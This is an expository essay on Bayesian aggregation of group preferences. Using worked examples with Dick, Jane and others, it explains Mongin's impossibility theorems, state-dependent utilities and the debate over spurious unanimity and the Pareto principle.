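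But the rule breaks the Archimedean axiom. The group prefers the bet on E to a lottery with a 0.1 chance of r*, because Dick is indifferent and Jane prefers the bet. If the chance of r* rises at all above 0.1, Dick prefers the lottery, so the group must too. The axiom requires the group to keep preferring the bet when the improvement is small enough. This seems a fairly mild departure from Bayesian rationality, but the rule also concedes little to Jane, whose preference counts only when Dick is indifferent.

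A weaker requirement, that the group be indifferent between two acts whenever both members are, doesn't allow a compromise either. If e = 0, Dick and Jane are both indifferent between F and G, but the midpoint agent prefers G by 0.015. Mongin shows that the only new solutions are groups whose preferences reverse those of one member. A group that always wanted the opposite of what Dick wanted would meet the requirement, because it would be indifferent whenever he was, but it would be a strange way to represent him and Jane.

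### Agents with opposite tastes

The theorem's only exception is when Dick and Jane have exactly opposite utilities. No prize or lottery over prizes is then better than another for both of them, so they have nothing to use as r* and r_*.

The theorem can apply even when two agents rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose that Dick gives a concert utility 1, a film 0.5 and a play 0, while Jane gives the concert 0, the film 0.6 and the play 1. Both prefer the film to a lottery with a 0.45 chance of the concert and a 0.55 chance of the play, since the lottery is worth only 0.45 to Dick and 0.55 to Jane. The film can then serve as r* and the lottery as r_*, so the theorem applies. Mongin proves that there is always such a pair unless the agents' utilities are exactly the same or exactly opposed.

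Now suppose that Jane's utilities are the exact reverse of Dick's. She gives r_* utility 1, r* utility 0 and r utility 0.9. If she also shared Dick's beliefs, they would have no preferences in common. According to Kadane's 1985 paper, *Note—Opposition of Interest in Subjective Bayesian Theory*, two agents who each have a single probability and utility have diametrically opposed interests only if their utilities can be scaled to sum to zero and they also assign the same probability to every uncertain event.

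Dick assigns E a probability of 0.1 and Jane assigns it 0.3, but they can still agree about some acts. Consider three acts whose only possible outcomes are r* and r_*.

| Act | Chance of r* if E occurs | Chance of r* if E does not occur | Value to Dick | Value to Jane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Dick and Jane each prefer both B and C to A. Dick prefers B to A because it gives him a better chance of r* in the state he expects. Jane prefers B to A because it rules out r* if E occurs, and she thinks E is more likely than he does.

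A group with P(E) = 0.2 cannot respect both of these preferences, whichever member's tastes it adopts. For this group, the overall chance of r* is 0.5 under A, 0.48 under B and 0.52 under C, so it prefers A to B if it shares Dick's tastes and A to C if it shares Jane's. The same kind of comparison rules out every probability strictly between 0.1 and 0.3.

The second proof shows which group models survive. Since Jane's utility is the reverse of Dick's, adding her expected utility to his amounts to subtracting her probabilities from his, with suitable weights, and keeping his utility. The result always factors into a probability and a utility, as long as none of the probabilities comes out negative. If Jane's weight is t times Dick's, and t is no more than one third, the group has Dick's tastes and

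P(E) = (0.1 − 0.3t) / (1 − t).

The group's probability of E is Dick's own 0.1 when t = 0, 0.05 when t = 0.2, and 0 when t = 1/3. Giving Jane more influence moves the group's belief further from hers. This makes sense because a group with Dick's tastes that thinks E very unlikely is more willing than Dick to give up chances of r* in state E, and those are the chances Jane most wants to remove.

The surviving models therefore have either Dick's tastes and a P(E) of at most 0.1 or, if Jane has enough weight, her tastes and a P(E) of at least 0.3. Any of them that gives both agents some weight also satisfies the strong Pareto condition, which no group model can do when the theorem applies. They meet the definition of a Bayesian compromise, although none has a P(E) between 0.1 and 0.3, as most people would expect of a compromise between those values.

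## Larger groups and the earlier impossibility theorems

Members of a larger group can disagree about F and G, the acts that ruled out every compromise between Dick and Jane. Suppose Tom has Dick's belief and Jane's utility, so P(E) = 0.1 and U(r) = 0.4, and Mary has Jane's belief and Dick's utility, so P(E) = 0.3 and U(r) = 0.1. Tom and Mary occupy the other two corners of the rectangle. Dick and Jane each prefer F to G by e, while Tom and Mary each prefer G to F by 0.03 − e.

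### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Dick and Jane between them hold the beliefs 0.1 and 0.3 and the utilities 0.1 and 0.4, and so do Tom and Mary. The pairs differ only in which belief goes with which utility, but both members of one pair prefer F and both members of the other prefer G.

This is a problem for any group that derives its probability from its members' probabilities alone and its utility from their utilities alone. A board does this if it first agrees on a forecast and then decides separately what it wants. If the board also treats its members alike, it must assign the same P(E) and U(r) to both pairs, because the two pairs supply the same probabilities and utilities. It therefore ranks F and G the same way in both cases and contradicts the preference of at least one pair. Equal averaging, for example, gives the midpoint of the rectangle, where G is better by 0.015 − e,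 which agrees with Tom and Mary's preference but not with Dick and Jane's.

Giving the better forecaster more say about E does not avoid the contradiction. If we list Dick before Jane and Tom before Mary, the beliefs come in the same order for both pairs, and only the utilities are swapped. The same contradiction therefore follows however heavily the board weights the first member's forecast, as long as it treats the two utilities alike.

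Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assumed that the group pools beliefs and values separately, adopts any belief all its members share, and always makes Pareto optimal choices. They proved, without assuming equal treatment, that the group's belief must then be dictatorial.

For two people whose tastes are not exactly opposite, the 1989 theorem gives a short proof. Suppose the group adopts Dick's probability when he and Jane assign 0.1 and 0.3. It must then copy his utility whenever their utilities differ, since the only permitted model with his probability is his own. If the probabilities then change while the utilities stay fixed, the group still has Dick's utility, so it must copy his new probability too. The group therefore always adopts Dick's probability and utility, whatever he and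 Jane come to think.

Economists call a list of everyone's opinions a profile. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem is about rules that have to work for every profile. It implies that a rule without a dictator over beliefs fails for some profile, but not that it fails for any particular one. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that, in a group of two, compromise fails for every profile in which the two people differ in both belief and value, however the group arrives at its probability and utility. This result does not extend to larger groups.

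### A group of four

If Dick, Jane, Tom and Mary form one group, they have no shared preference between F and G. In general, a new member can remove shared preferences but never add any, so the weak Pareto condition is less restrictive for a larger group.

For these four, it asks so little that every point in the rectangle satisfies it. The midpoint corresponds to equal weights.

| Member | P(E) | U(r) | Value of "r if E occurs, otherwise r_*" |
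|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Mary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The average of the four expected utilities, 0.05, equals 0.2 × 0.25, so one probability and one utility reproduce it. With Dick and Jane alone, the average was 0.065, which did not match.

To reach another point, let s be the total weight of the two members who assign E a probability of 0.3, and let t be the total weight of the two whose utility for r is 0.4. Give Dick the weight (1 − s)(1 − t), Tom (1 − s)t, Mary s(1 − t) and Jane st. The weighted sum of the four products is then a single product:

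[(1 − s) × 0.1 + s × 0.3] × [(1 − t) × 0.1 + t × 0.4].

The first bracket is the group's P(E) and the second is its U(r). As s and t run from 0 to 1, these two values cover the whole rectangle. In the rectangle's interior, all four members have positive weight, so the group also satisfies the strong Pareto condition.

However, the group cannot choose its weights freely, because Dick's weight times Jane's must equal Tom's weight times Mary's. If Dick had a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, these products would be 0.08 and 0.04, and no Bayesian agent could rank acts by the weighted sum.

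Separate pooling remains a problem even for four people. If a second Dick and a second Jane replace Tom and Mary, the group still contains each belief twice and each utility twice, so a board that pools beliefs and utilities separately and treats its members alike must choose the same point as before. But this group unanimously prefers F, and only Dick's and Jane's corners are allowed. For two Toms and two Marys, only the other two corners are allowed, so no single point works for both groups.

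### Groups of three

If Mary leaves, the remaining three members have a new shared preference. As before, any chance not listed in acts H and K goes to r_*.

| Act | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.9 chance of r | 0.04 + e chance of r* |
| K | 0.36 − e chance of r* | 0.1 chance of r |

Calculating as before gives

EU(H) − EU(K) = (P − 0.1) × (U − 0.4) + e.

The product is zero for Dick and Tom, whose P is 0.1, and for Jane, whose U is 0.4, so all three prefer H by e. At any point in the rectangle where P is above 0.1 and U is below 0.4, the product is negative, and a group at that point prefers K if e is small enough. For example, averaging the three equally gives P(E) of about 0.167 and U(r) = 0.3, so the group prefers K by about 0.0067 − e.

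This leaves the two edges of the rectangle that meet at Tom's corner. Along one, the group has the belief that Dick and Tom share, and Jane has zero weight. Along the other, the group has the utility that Tom and Jane share, and Dick has zero weight.

Suppose the group is halfway between Tom and Jane, with P(E) = 0.2 and U(r) = 0.4. Like them, it is indifferent between r for certain and a 0.4 chance of r*. Dick much prefers the lottery, which has a utility of 0.4 for him, while r has a utility of 0.1. The group remains indifferent even though neither Tom nor Jane prefers r. Every compromise for these three therefore satisfies the weak Pareto condition but not the strong one.

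A different third member can make a full compromise possible, even if every two members then differ in both belief and value. Replace Tom with Ruth, who has P(E) = 0.7 and U(r) = 0.16. The average probability is about 0.367, the average utility is 0.22, and the average of the three products is (0.01 + 0.12 + 0.112) / 3, or about 0.081. This exactly equals the product of the two averages, so the group can give Dick, Jane and Ruth equal weight and still be Bayesian.

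This works because Ruth changes how beliefs and values are correlated across the group. If the members' weights w add up to 1, the weighted average of their products minus the product of their weighted averages is the covariance of belief and utility. It equals the sum, over all pairs of members i and j, of

wᵢ × wⱼ × (pᵢ − pⱼ) × (uᵢ − uⱼ).

A compromise is possible only if this sum is zero. A pair contributes a positive amount if the member with the higher probability also has the higher utility, a negative amount if that member has the lower utility, and nothing if the two members have the same probability or the same utility. If we leave out the weights, which are equal, Dick and Jane contribute 0.06, Dick and Ruth 0.036, and Jane and Ruth −0.096, which add up to zero. In the group of Dick, Tom and Jane, only Dick and Jane contribute anything, so the sum cannot be zero.

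With one event and one prize between best and worst, a group can therefore give every member positive weight in just two cases. Either no two members differ in both probability and utility, or some pairs contribute positive amounts to the covariance and others negative amounts. In the second case, shifting weight from one kind of pair to the other changes the sign of the covariance, so some intermediate weights make it zero.

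J. H. Goodman wrote a doctoral thesis in 1988 on when group compromises exist. Mongin cites it, along with his own example, to show that groups of three or more can have non-dictatorial compromises.

### Mongin's diversity condition

Compromise becomes harder with more prizes or more events, because one set of weights has to make the covariance zero for every combination of an event and a prize. Suppose the group of four discovers a fourth prize, q, to which Dick and Tom give utility 0.5 and Jane and Mary 0.4. Dick and Tom now value q more than Jane and Mary do, and they also think E less likely. Every pair that differs about both E and q therefore contributes a negative amount to the covariance, and no pair contributes a positive one. Any compromise must give zero weight either to both Dick and Tom or to both Jane and Mary.

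Mongin (1998), in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility-Theory*, states a general impossibility theorem for groups whose probabilities or utilities are "sufficiently diverse". For utilities, this means that they are affinely independent, so no member's utility equals a sum of positive or negative multiples of the others' utilities plus a constant. Equivalently, for each member there are two lotteries such that this member prefers one of them and everyone else is indifferent.

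These lotteries lead quickly to the theorem. The equation from the two-person proof extends to any number of members. For every state s and every prize or lottery x, the sum over all members i of

wᵢ × Uᵢ(x) × [P(s) − Pᵢ(s)]

must be zero. Take the two lotteries between which only Jane has a preference, and subtract the equation for one from the equation for the other. Every term but Jane's cancels, which leaves

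w_Jane × (the difference in Jane's utility) × [P(s) − P_Jane(s)] = 0.

So either Jane has zero weight or the group has her probability for every state. The same holds for every other member, so all members with positive weight must have the same beliefs. If no two members have the same beliefs, the group copies one of them.

Mongin also proves a counterpart for diverse beliefs. If nobody's probabilities can be written as a sum of multiples of the others', all members with positive weight must have the same utility, up to the choice of zero and unit. The strong Pareto condition requires everyone to have positive weight, so under it a group with diverse beliefs must share the same utility, just as a group with diverse utilities must share the same beliefs. In his earlier work on Savage's framework, Mongin noted that other solutions may exist if the opinions are not independent.

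The group of four does not meet Mongin's condition. Mary has the same utility as Dick, so Dick is never the only one with a preference between two lotteries, and Tom has the same beliefs as Dick. No group of more than two can meet the condition with three prizes and two states, because n people need at least n + 1 prizes to have affinely independent utilities and at least n states to have independent probabilities. This is why Ruth's group can compromise although all its members disagree.

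A group can lack diversity and still have no compromise that gives everyone weight, as with Dick, Tom and Jane. Mongin calls the diversity condition "more technical, less interpretable" than the requirement that two people differ. It seems likely to hold for a small committee that faces many outcomes, unless some members have the same tastes. However, it cannot hold for a million voters and ten outcomes.

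Hammond's agents, who care only about their own rewards, automatically satisfy the condition on utilities, because two outcomes that differ only in Jane's reward matter only to Jane. Hammond compared two ways for a society to judge a policy under uncertainty. It can combine people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities, or it can assign a social utility to each outcome and average those utilities using its own probabilities. If society cares about everyone, the two methods agree only when people have the same beliefs and society adds up their utilities. So for self-interested people, every profile with different beliefs fails.

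### Comparison with Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow also derived dictatorship in the best-known impossibility theorem in economics, published in 1951. He considered rules that turn any combination of members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required the rule to respect unanimous preferences. He also required the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Any rule that meets both requirements has a dictator, one fixed member whose strict preferences the group always follows.

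Arrow's independence condition prevents the group from using the strength of its members' preferences. Brandl gives an example with three acts, f, g and h, which are worth 1, 0 and α to one agent and 0, 1 and α to another. Under Arrow's condition, the group must rank the three acts the same way for every α strictly between 0 and 1. But it seems reasonable to rank h last if α is close to 0 and first if α is close to 1. A group that can compare its members' utilities can do this by adding them up, and Arrow's theorem then no longer applies.

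Dick and Jane cannot escape in this way. The 1989 theorem already allows the group to use the strength of their preferences and to compare their utilities. A comparison would tell the group which weight w to use, but every w strictly between 0 and 1 gives a weighted sum that no Bayesian agent could have. The proof also uses only the profile that Dick and Jane actually have, so it needs no condition on how the group's ranking should change when its members' opinions do.

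For the same reason, an autocratic solution need not make anyone a dictator in Arrow's sense. Suppose Dick and Jane agree to copy whichever of them made the better forecasts in the previous year. Neither is a dictator, since each may prevail in some years. But the group copies one of them completely in any given year, so they share power over time but don't compromise on any decision.

### Agents who are not strictly Bayesian

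In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) examines whether requiring less than full Bayesian rationality avoids these results. He keeps the ordering and Archimedean axioms but applies independence only to lotteries with known chances. He also requires an agent to prefer one act to another if the first act's outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Many models of cautious choice meet these conditions, including some in which an agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected utility in that range.

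Zuber allows both the group and its members to have such preferences and assumes that the members' utilities are diverse in Mongin's sense. He proves that the group can satisfy the strong Pareto condition only if everyone, including the group, maximises expected utility with the same probabilities. So letting the group be cautious does not help Dick and Jane. The theorem also implies that cautious members may be impossible to combine even if they have the same beliefs.

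Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bob both think the probability of E could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and judge each policy by its lowest expected value over that range. Each cares only about their own money and values it in proportion to its amount. One policy pays Ann $10 if E occurs and pays Bob $10 if it does not. Its lowest expected value is $3 for each of them, so both prefer a policy that pays each of them $4 for certain. But a group that gives them equal weight adds their payoffs together, which removes the risk that each of them faces. It values the first policy at 10 whether or not E occurs and the second at 8, so it must prefer the first even though both members prefer the second.

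Weakening the Pareto condition helps only a little because, as Zuber notes, the weak version lets the group copy one member's preferences. Letting the group's values vary with the state can help Bayesian agents with different beliefs, but it does not help agents who depart from expected utility.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* instead relaxes completeness, and sometimes transitivity. Its agents may leave acts unranked. Each agent gives every probability a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The agent finds f at least as good as g if, under every probability, the expected utility of f plus the penalty is at least the expected utility of g. A large penalty makes this test easy to pass, so implausible probabilities seldom affect the comparison.

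If utilities are diverse and unbounded, the Pareto principle again makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The group's penalty for each probability must also be at least as large as each member's penalty multiplied by that member's weight. The group must give some probability a penalty of zero, so every member with positive weight must give that probability a penalty of zero too. So the group can give every member positive weight only if there is a probability that all of them consider most plausible.

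For example, suppose Dick's penalty for a probability p of E is (p − 0.1)² and Jane's is (p − 0.3)². At p = 0.2 both penalties are only 0.01, so neither finds this value very implausible. But no value of p makes both penalties zero, so Dick or Jane must have zero weight. This would be true even if their penalties were zero at 0.19 and 0.20 instead.

The result is different if each agent has a range of probabilities and treats every value inside it as equally plausible. Such agents have transitive preferences, whereas agents with graded penalties may not. An earlier theorem by Danan and colleagues, which the paper generalises, implies that agents with ranges can all have positive weight if their ranges overlap. If Dick's range ran from 0.05 to 0.2 and Jane's from 0.15 to 0.35, the group could adopt the range from 0.15 to 0.2. It could also adopt a single probability from the overlap, such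 as 0.17, in which case it would be strictly Bayesian and rank all acts while still giving both members weight.

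## Letting the group's values depend on the state of the world

A weighted average of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities satisfies every axiom except state-independence. An obvious remedy is to drop that axiom for the group, so a prize can be worth more to the group in one state than in another.

There are independent reasons to doubt the axiom. In the standard counterexample, the agent lives in some states and dies in others, and a large fortune is worth much less to her if she will die tomorrow. Mongin notes that insurance economics has many milder cases. A theory of rational choice should probably allow such preferences, and it would be odd to hold a group to a stricter standard than its members.

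### A compromise for every weight

Once the group's utility may vary with the state, the group can use any weighted sum. If both weights are positive, the sum satisfies both the strong and weak Pareto conditions. No state-independent group model could satisfy both for Dick and Jane. If r* is worth 1 and r_* is worth 0 in both states, the group's preferences imply the following about r for several values of Jane's weight w.

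| Jane's weight | P(E) | Value of r if E occurs | Value of r if E does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Dick alone) | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.231 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.389 | 0.363 |
| 1 (Jane alone) | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The value of r is the same in both states only when one member has all the weight.

The equal-weight group agrees with Dick and Jane about F and G, the acts that excluded the midpoint of the rectangle. With e = 0.01, F is worth 0.8 × 0.325 = 0.26 to the group if E occurs, and G is worth 0.205. If E does not occur, F is worth 0.045 and G about 0.046. Overall, F is worth 0.088 and G 0.078, so the group prefers F.

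### Why choices no longer fix the group's belief

The table assumes that r* is worth 1 to the group in both states, but nothing in the group's preferences over acts supports this. Those preferences determine only the product of a state's probability and a prize's utility in that state, so we can raise a state's probability and lower the utilities in that state to match without changing those preferences.

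For example, the equal-weight group gives the bet on E a value of 0.2. This could be a probability of 0.2 times a utility of 1, or a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 0.4. If all the other probabilities and utilities are also adjusted so that their products stay the same, the two descriptions give the same ranking.

| P(E) | r if E occurs | r* if E occurs | r if E does not occur | r* if E does not occur |
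|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.325 | 1 | 0.231 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.60 |

Both descriptions give the same choices between acts and the same ratio of r to r*, which is 0.13/0.40 = 0.325 if E occurs and 0.37/1.60 = 0.231 if it does not. But under one description the group thinks E unlikely, as both its members do, and under the other it thinks E as likely as not. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would fit the same choices if the group's values in each state were adjusted to match. The earlier argument that the weak Pareto condition confines the group's P(E) to the range from 0.1 to 0.3 no longer applies, because it assumed that r* is worth the same in both states.

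The aim was to find a single probability and a single utility for the group, but here the probability is arbitrary. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* describes the result as a continuum of possible compromises, but with "extreme underdetermination". Mongin concludes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

Dick's choices alone don't determine his probability for E either, since an agent who thought E as likely as not could rank all acts exactly as he does. To infer a probability from Dick's choices, the observer has to assume that each prize is worth the same to Dick in every state. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Partially Ordered Preferences*, call this assumption "ineffable" in a language that contains only preferences over acts. The observer therefore needs more evidence about Dick as well, but this does not make the group's probability any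 less arbitrary.

### Hypothetical choices as evidence

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposed a source of such evidence. Besides the agent's actual preferences, the observer learns what the agent would prefer if the states had stipulated probabilities. Since the observer knows those probabilities, the hypothetical preferences determine the utility of each prize in each state. The actual preferences then determine the agent's own probabilities.

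Suppose an agent, Don, ranks all acts as Dick does but thinks E as likely as not. Don's utilities are 0.2 times Dick's if E occurs and 1.8 times Dick's if it does not. Both men value a promise of r* if E does not occur nine times as much as a promise of r* if E occurs.

If Dick and Don both suppose that E has an even chance, Dick becomes indifferent between the two promises. The factor of nine in his actual choices must therefore come from his beliefs, and his P(E) is 0.1. Don still values r* nine times as much if E does not occur, so his factor of nine comes entirely from his utilities, and his P(E) is 0.5.

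The procedure needs a link between the two sets of preferences, so Schmeidler and colleagues assume that the stipulated probabilities don't change how the agent ranks prizes within each state, at least in states that matter to his actual choices. A later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), uses lotteries over state-prize pairs and also requires the agent's two rankings to agree within each state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane call a utility that may vary with the state "identifiable" when evidence of this kind determines it.

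The method determines only the relative probabilities of the states in which a person cares what she gets. If she does not care what happens to her money after her death, for example, her actual choices look the same whether she thinks death likely or impossible. If she is just as indifferent in the hypothetical choices, they don't reveal how likely she thinks death is either.

A more basic worry is whether the hypothetical question makes sense. Mongin points out that an agent might attach no meaning to a preference based on a probability that isn't his own. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that the method relies on what people say rather than what they choose, and he considered such statements unreliable. Mongin uses the method anyway because he thinks the alternatives are no better. Some identify the probability only in part, some have the same practical difficulty, and others depart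 further from Bayesian theory. The question seems intelligible enough for Dick and Jane, since people routinely discuss what they would do if the chance of rain were one in two.

### The theorem of 1991

Suppose, as Mongin does, that the group also has identifiable utilities and must respect unanimity in both actual and hypothetical choices. If the odds of E were stipulated to be even, Dick and Jane would each be indifferent between a promise of r* if E occurs and a promise of r* if it does not. The group must be indifferent too. Otherwise, the promise it liked less could be improved so slightly that the group would still rank it lower, even though Dick and Jane would both prefer it. So r* has the same utility for the group in both states, which rules out the description with P(E) = 0.5. With equal weights, the group must have P(E) = 0.2 and value r at 0.325 if E occurs and 0.231 if it does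 not.

But these values conflict with another hypothetical choice on which Dick and Jane agree. All the values below assume that E has a 50% chance.

| Agent | r if E occurs, otherwise r_* | r if E does not occur, otherwise a 0.01 chance of r* |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Jane | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| Equal-weight group | 0.163 | 0.121 |

Dick and Jane each value r equally in both states, so their choice depends only on the extra 0.01 chance of r*. The group values r much more if E occurs, so it makes the opposite choice. Dick and Jane have the same beliefs for the purpose of this choice, so it is hard to excuse the group by saying that they agree for incompatible reasons.

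The general argument also covers members whose own utilities vary with the state. Set the utility of r_* to zero in every state. By the weighted-sum theorem, the actual preferences require, for every state s and prize x,

P(s) × U(s, x) = a × P_Dick(s) × U_Dick(s, x) + b × P_Jane(s) × U_Jane(s, x).

The stipulated probabilities are the same for everyone, so they cancel from the corresponding equation for the hypothetical preferences:

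U(s, x) = c × U_Dick(s, x) + d × U_Jane(s, x).

The weights c and d may differ from a and b, but they are the same in every state. So if neither member's utility varies with the state, the group's cannot vary either, and Dick and Jane face the same problem as before.

Substituting the hypothetical equation into the actual one gives

[c × P(s) − a × P_Dick(s)] × U_Dick(s, x) + [d × P(s) − b × P_Jane(s)] × U_Jane(s, x) = 0.

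Dick and Jane have different values in state s if their utilities there differ by more than a choice of zero and unit. If their values differ in this way and are not exact opposites, both brackets must be zero, so P(s) equals a/c times Dick's probability of s and also b/d times Jane's. Because a/c and b/d don't vary between such states, Dick and Jane must agree on the states' relative probabilities if both have positive weight.

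In a state where Dick and Jane have the same values, the equation determines the group's probability but doesn't restrict Dick's or Jane's. When the members give every state nonzero probability, and any states in which their values are alike also have the same best and worst prizes for both, agreement about relative probabilities is sufficient for a compromise as well as necessary.

Theorem 4 of *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* gives necessary and sufficient conditions in a slightly different version of this framework. Mongin reports that these conditions come close to requiring that, for each state, the two agents agree either on the state's probability or on their values in it. In his own framework, the algebra requires agreement only on relative probabilities, which is a slightly weaker requirement.

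An example adapted from Mongin shows how much freedom this leaves. Two people are planning a holiday, and the weather will be excellent, fair or bad. In excellent or fair weather, one wants to climb and the other wants a picnic. In bad weather, neither cares about any activity and both want a refund, which gives them the same utility.

| Person | Excellent | Fair | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
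| Picnicker | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Equal-weight group | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The climber and the picnicker disagree about the chance of bad weather, but both think excellent and fair weather are equally likely, so a compromise exists. The group averages their probabilities and, in good weather, gives the climber's tastes twice the weight of the picnicker's. If the picnicker changed her probabilities of excellent and fair weather to 0.05 and 0.15, no compromise would exist, even though her probability of bad weather would still be 0.80.

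This explains why the conditions are so restrictive. Two people whose values differ in only one state can always compromise. If their values differ in two states, they can compromise only if they agree on the ratio of those states' probabilities, and each further state adds another ratio they must agree on. If their values differ in every state, as Dick's and Jane's do, they must have identical beliefs.

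Larger groups again have more freedom. Mongin constructs three experts, each of whom rules out a different one of three states and considers the other two equally likely. He gives them utilities that vary with the state, chosen so that the group can assign each state a probability of 1/3 and respect all unanimous preferences, actual and hypothetical, without copying any member. This works because the experts' utilities are not diverse in his sense. Where utilities are diverse, the group must adopt some member's relative probabilities. Mongin notes that one member could end up dictating the group's beliefs about some events while another dictates its values in other events.

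### What the group's changing values represent

The equal-weight group still ranks every act, and it respects every actual preference that Dick and Jane share. If they need only a ranking of acts, they might reasonably accept the group's ranking and ignore its hypothetical choices.

It also looks like a genuine bargain, because each of them has more say in the case that they consider more likely than the other does. Jane's valuation of r has three quarters of the weight if E occurs, and Dick's has 0.9/1.6, or about 56%, if it does not. By his own probabilities, Dick therefore expects his valuation to have 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5625, or about 53% of the weight. Jane's expected share, by her own probabilities, is also about 53%.

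It is much harder to see 0.325 and 0.231 as the group's values. A person wants an umbrella more in the rain because rain makes it useful, but nothing about E makes r better for Dick or for Jane. Suppose Jane came to share Dick's probability of 0.1 for E, while both kept their tastes. The equal-weight group would then value r at 0.25 in both states. Its value for r if E occurs would have fallen from 0.325 because Jane changed her opinion about how likely E is, and that opinion has no bearing on how good r would be if E occurred.

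So the varying utility seems mainly to record whose belief counts in which state. Dick and Jane can agree to act on the resulting ranking, but the ranking doesn't give them a common view of how likely E is or how good r is.

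## Whether a unanimous preference should bind the group

If dropping state-independence does not give Dick and Jane a real compromise, the other obvious premise to question is the weak Pareto condition. When Mongin surveyed the debate in 1997, most writers seemed more willing to give up this condition than the group's Bayesian rationality.

### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and both prefer to fight.

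A man with these utilities wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. Only one of them can win, so no single belief would make both men want the duel. If each had an even chance, the duel would be worth −2 to both. A group that gave the men equal weight would reject the duel whatever it believed about who would win, because one man gains 1 and the other loses 5 in either case. Yet the weak Pareto condition requires the group to prefer the duel because both men do.

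Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning a shared preference that rests on offsetting differences in belief and value. Dick and Jane's preference for F over G, the acts that ruled out the midpoint, is another example. Unlike the gentlemen, who want opposite things, Dick and Jane rank the three prizes alike. But with e = 0.01, both would be better off with G if the probability of E were 0.2.

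People can also agree on a procedure because their beliefs conflict. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which some voters favour an amendment, others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the electorate shares its view. Everyone then supports a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each side expects to win under it.

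Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel. They do not conclude that society should forbid it.

### Mongin's argument from reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997, gives a general argument for this claim. He imagines an observer who has to form a preference on the group's behalf, and he makes three assumptions:

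- the observer needs a reason to rank one option above another;
- the bare fact that the members prefer an option is not such a reason;
- the observer may consider only the members' preferences and their reasons for them, and may not add considerations of his own.

The observer's reasons therefore have to come from the members' reasons. If those conflict, he needs a way to decide between them, which the assumptions don't provide. So the members' agreement doesn't commit him to sharing their preference or to holding the opposite one.

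In Mongin's example, an international organisation could pay for a bridge between a poor country and a richer neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and think the country is too small to attract foreign business, so they expect the bridge to make life only a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

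The most doubtful assumption is that preferences are not reasons. Mongin points out that someone who prefers reading to gymnastics may have better reason to exercise, and that a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for her. These cases show that other considerations can outweigh a preference, but not that a preference counts for nothing. If everyone affected wants a bridge, that seems to be at least some reason to build it.

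One could also object that the members disagree about the reasons for building the bridge but not about whether to build it. On this view, the observer doesn't need to decide which camp is right, because the country should build the bridge in either case.

I think the best answer is that being right about the facts does not make someone's interests the only ones that matter. If the first gentleman is right that he will win, the duel is good for him but fatal for the other man, whose interests still count. Similarly, whether Dick or Jane is right about E, F is better than G by only 0.01 for the one who is right and worse by 0.02 for the other.

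This answer applies only where the members' beliefs differ, but Mongin extends his argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives easier. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but both favor the bridge because each camp thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. Mongin holds that this agreement is spurious too.

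That seems to prove too much, since much of ordinary politics works this way. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl recalls Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to no plan at all. Their aims differ, but neither is mistaken about what the plan would do. The group also doesn't need to discard such agreements to make compromise possible, since members with the same beliefs can compromise anyway.

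### Reasons to keep the condition

Metschl quotes Amartya Sen's remark that rejecting the Pareto principle "cannot be a source of great joy". A group's decisions are supposed to rest on what its members want, and the members may insist on their choice even after learning that they agree for different reasons. A planner with a duty to respect citizens' values may have no similar duty to respect their factual beliefs, but Dick and Jane have no planner above them. If their group chose G, it would overrule both of them, and there is nobody else it would be acting for.

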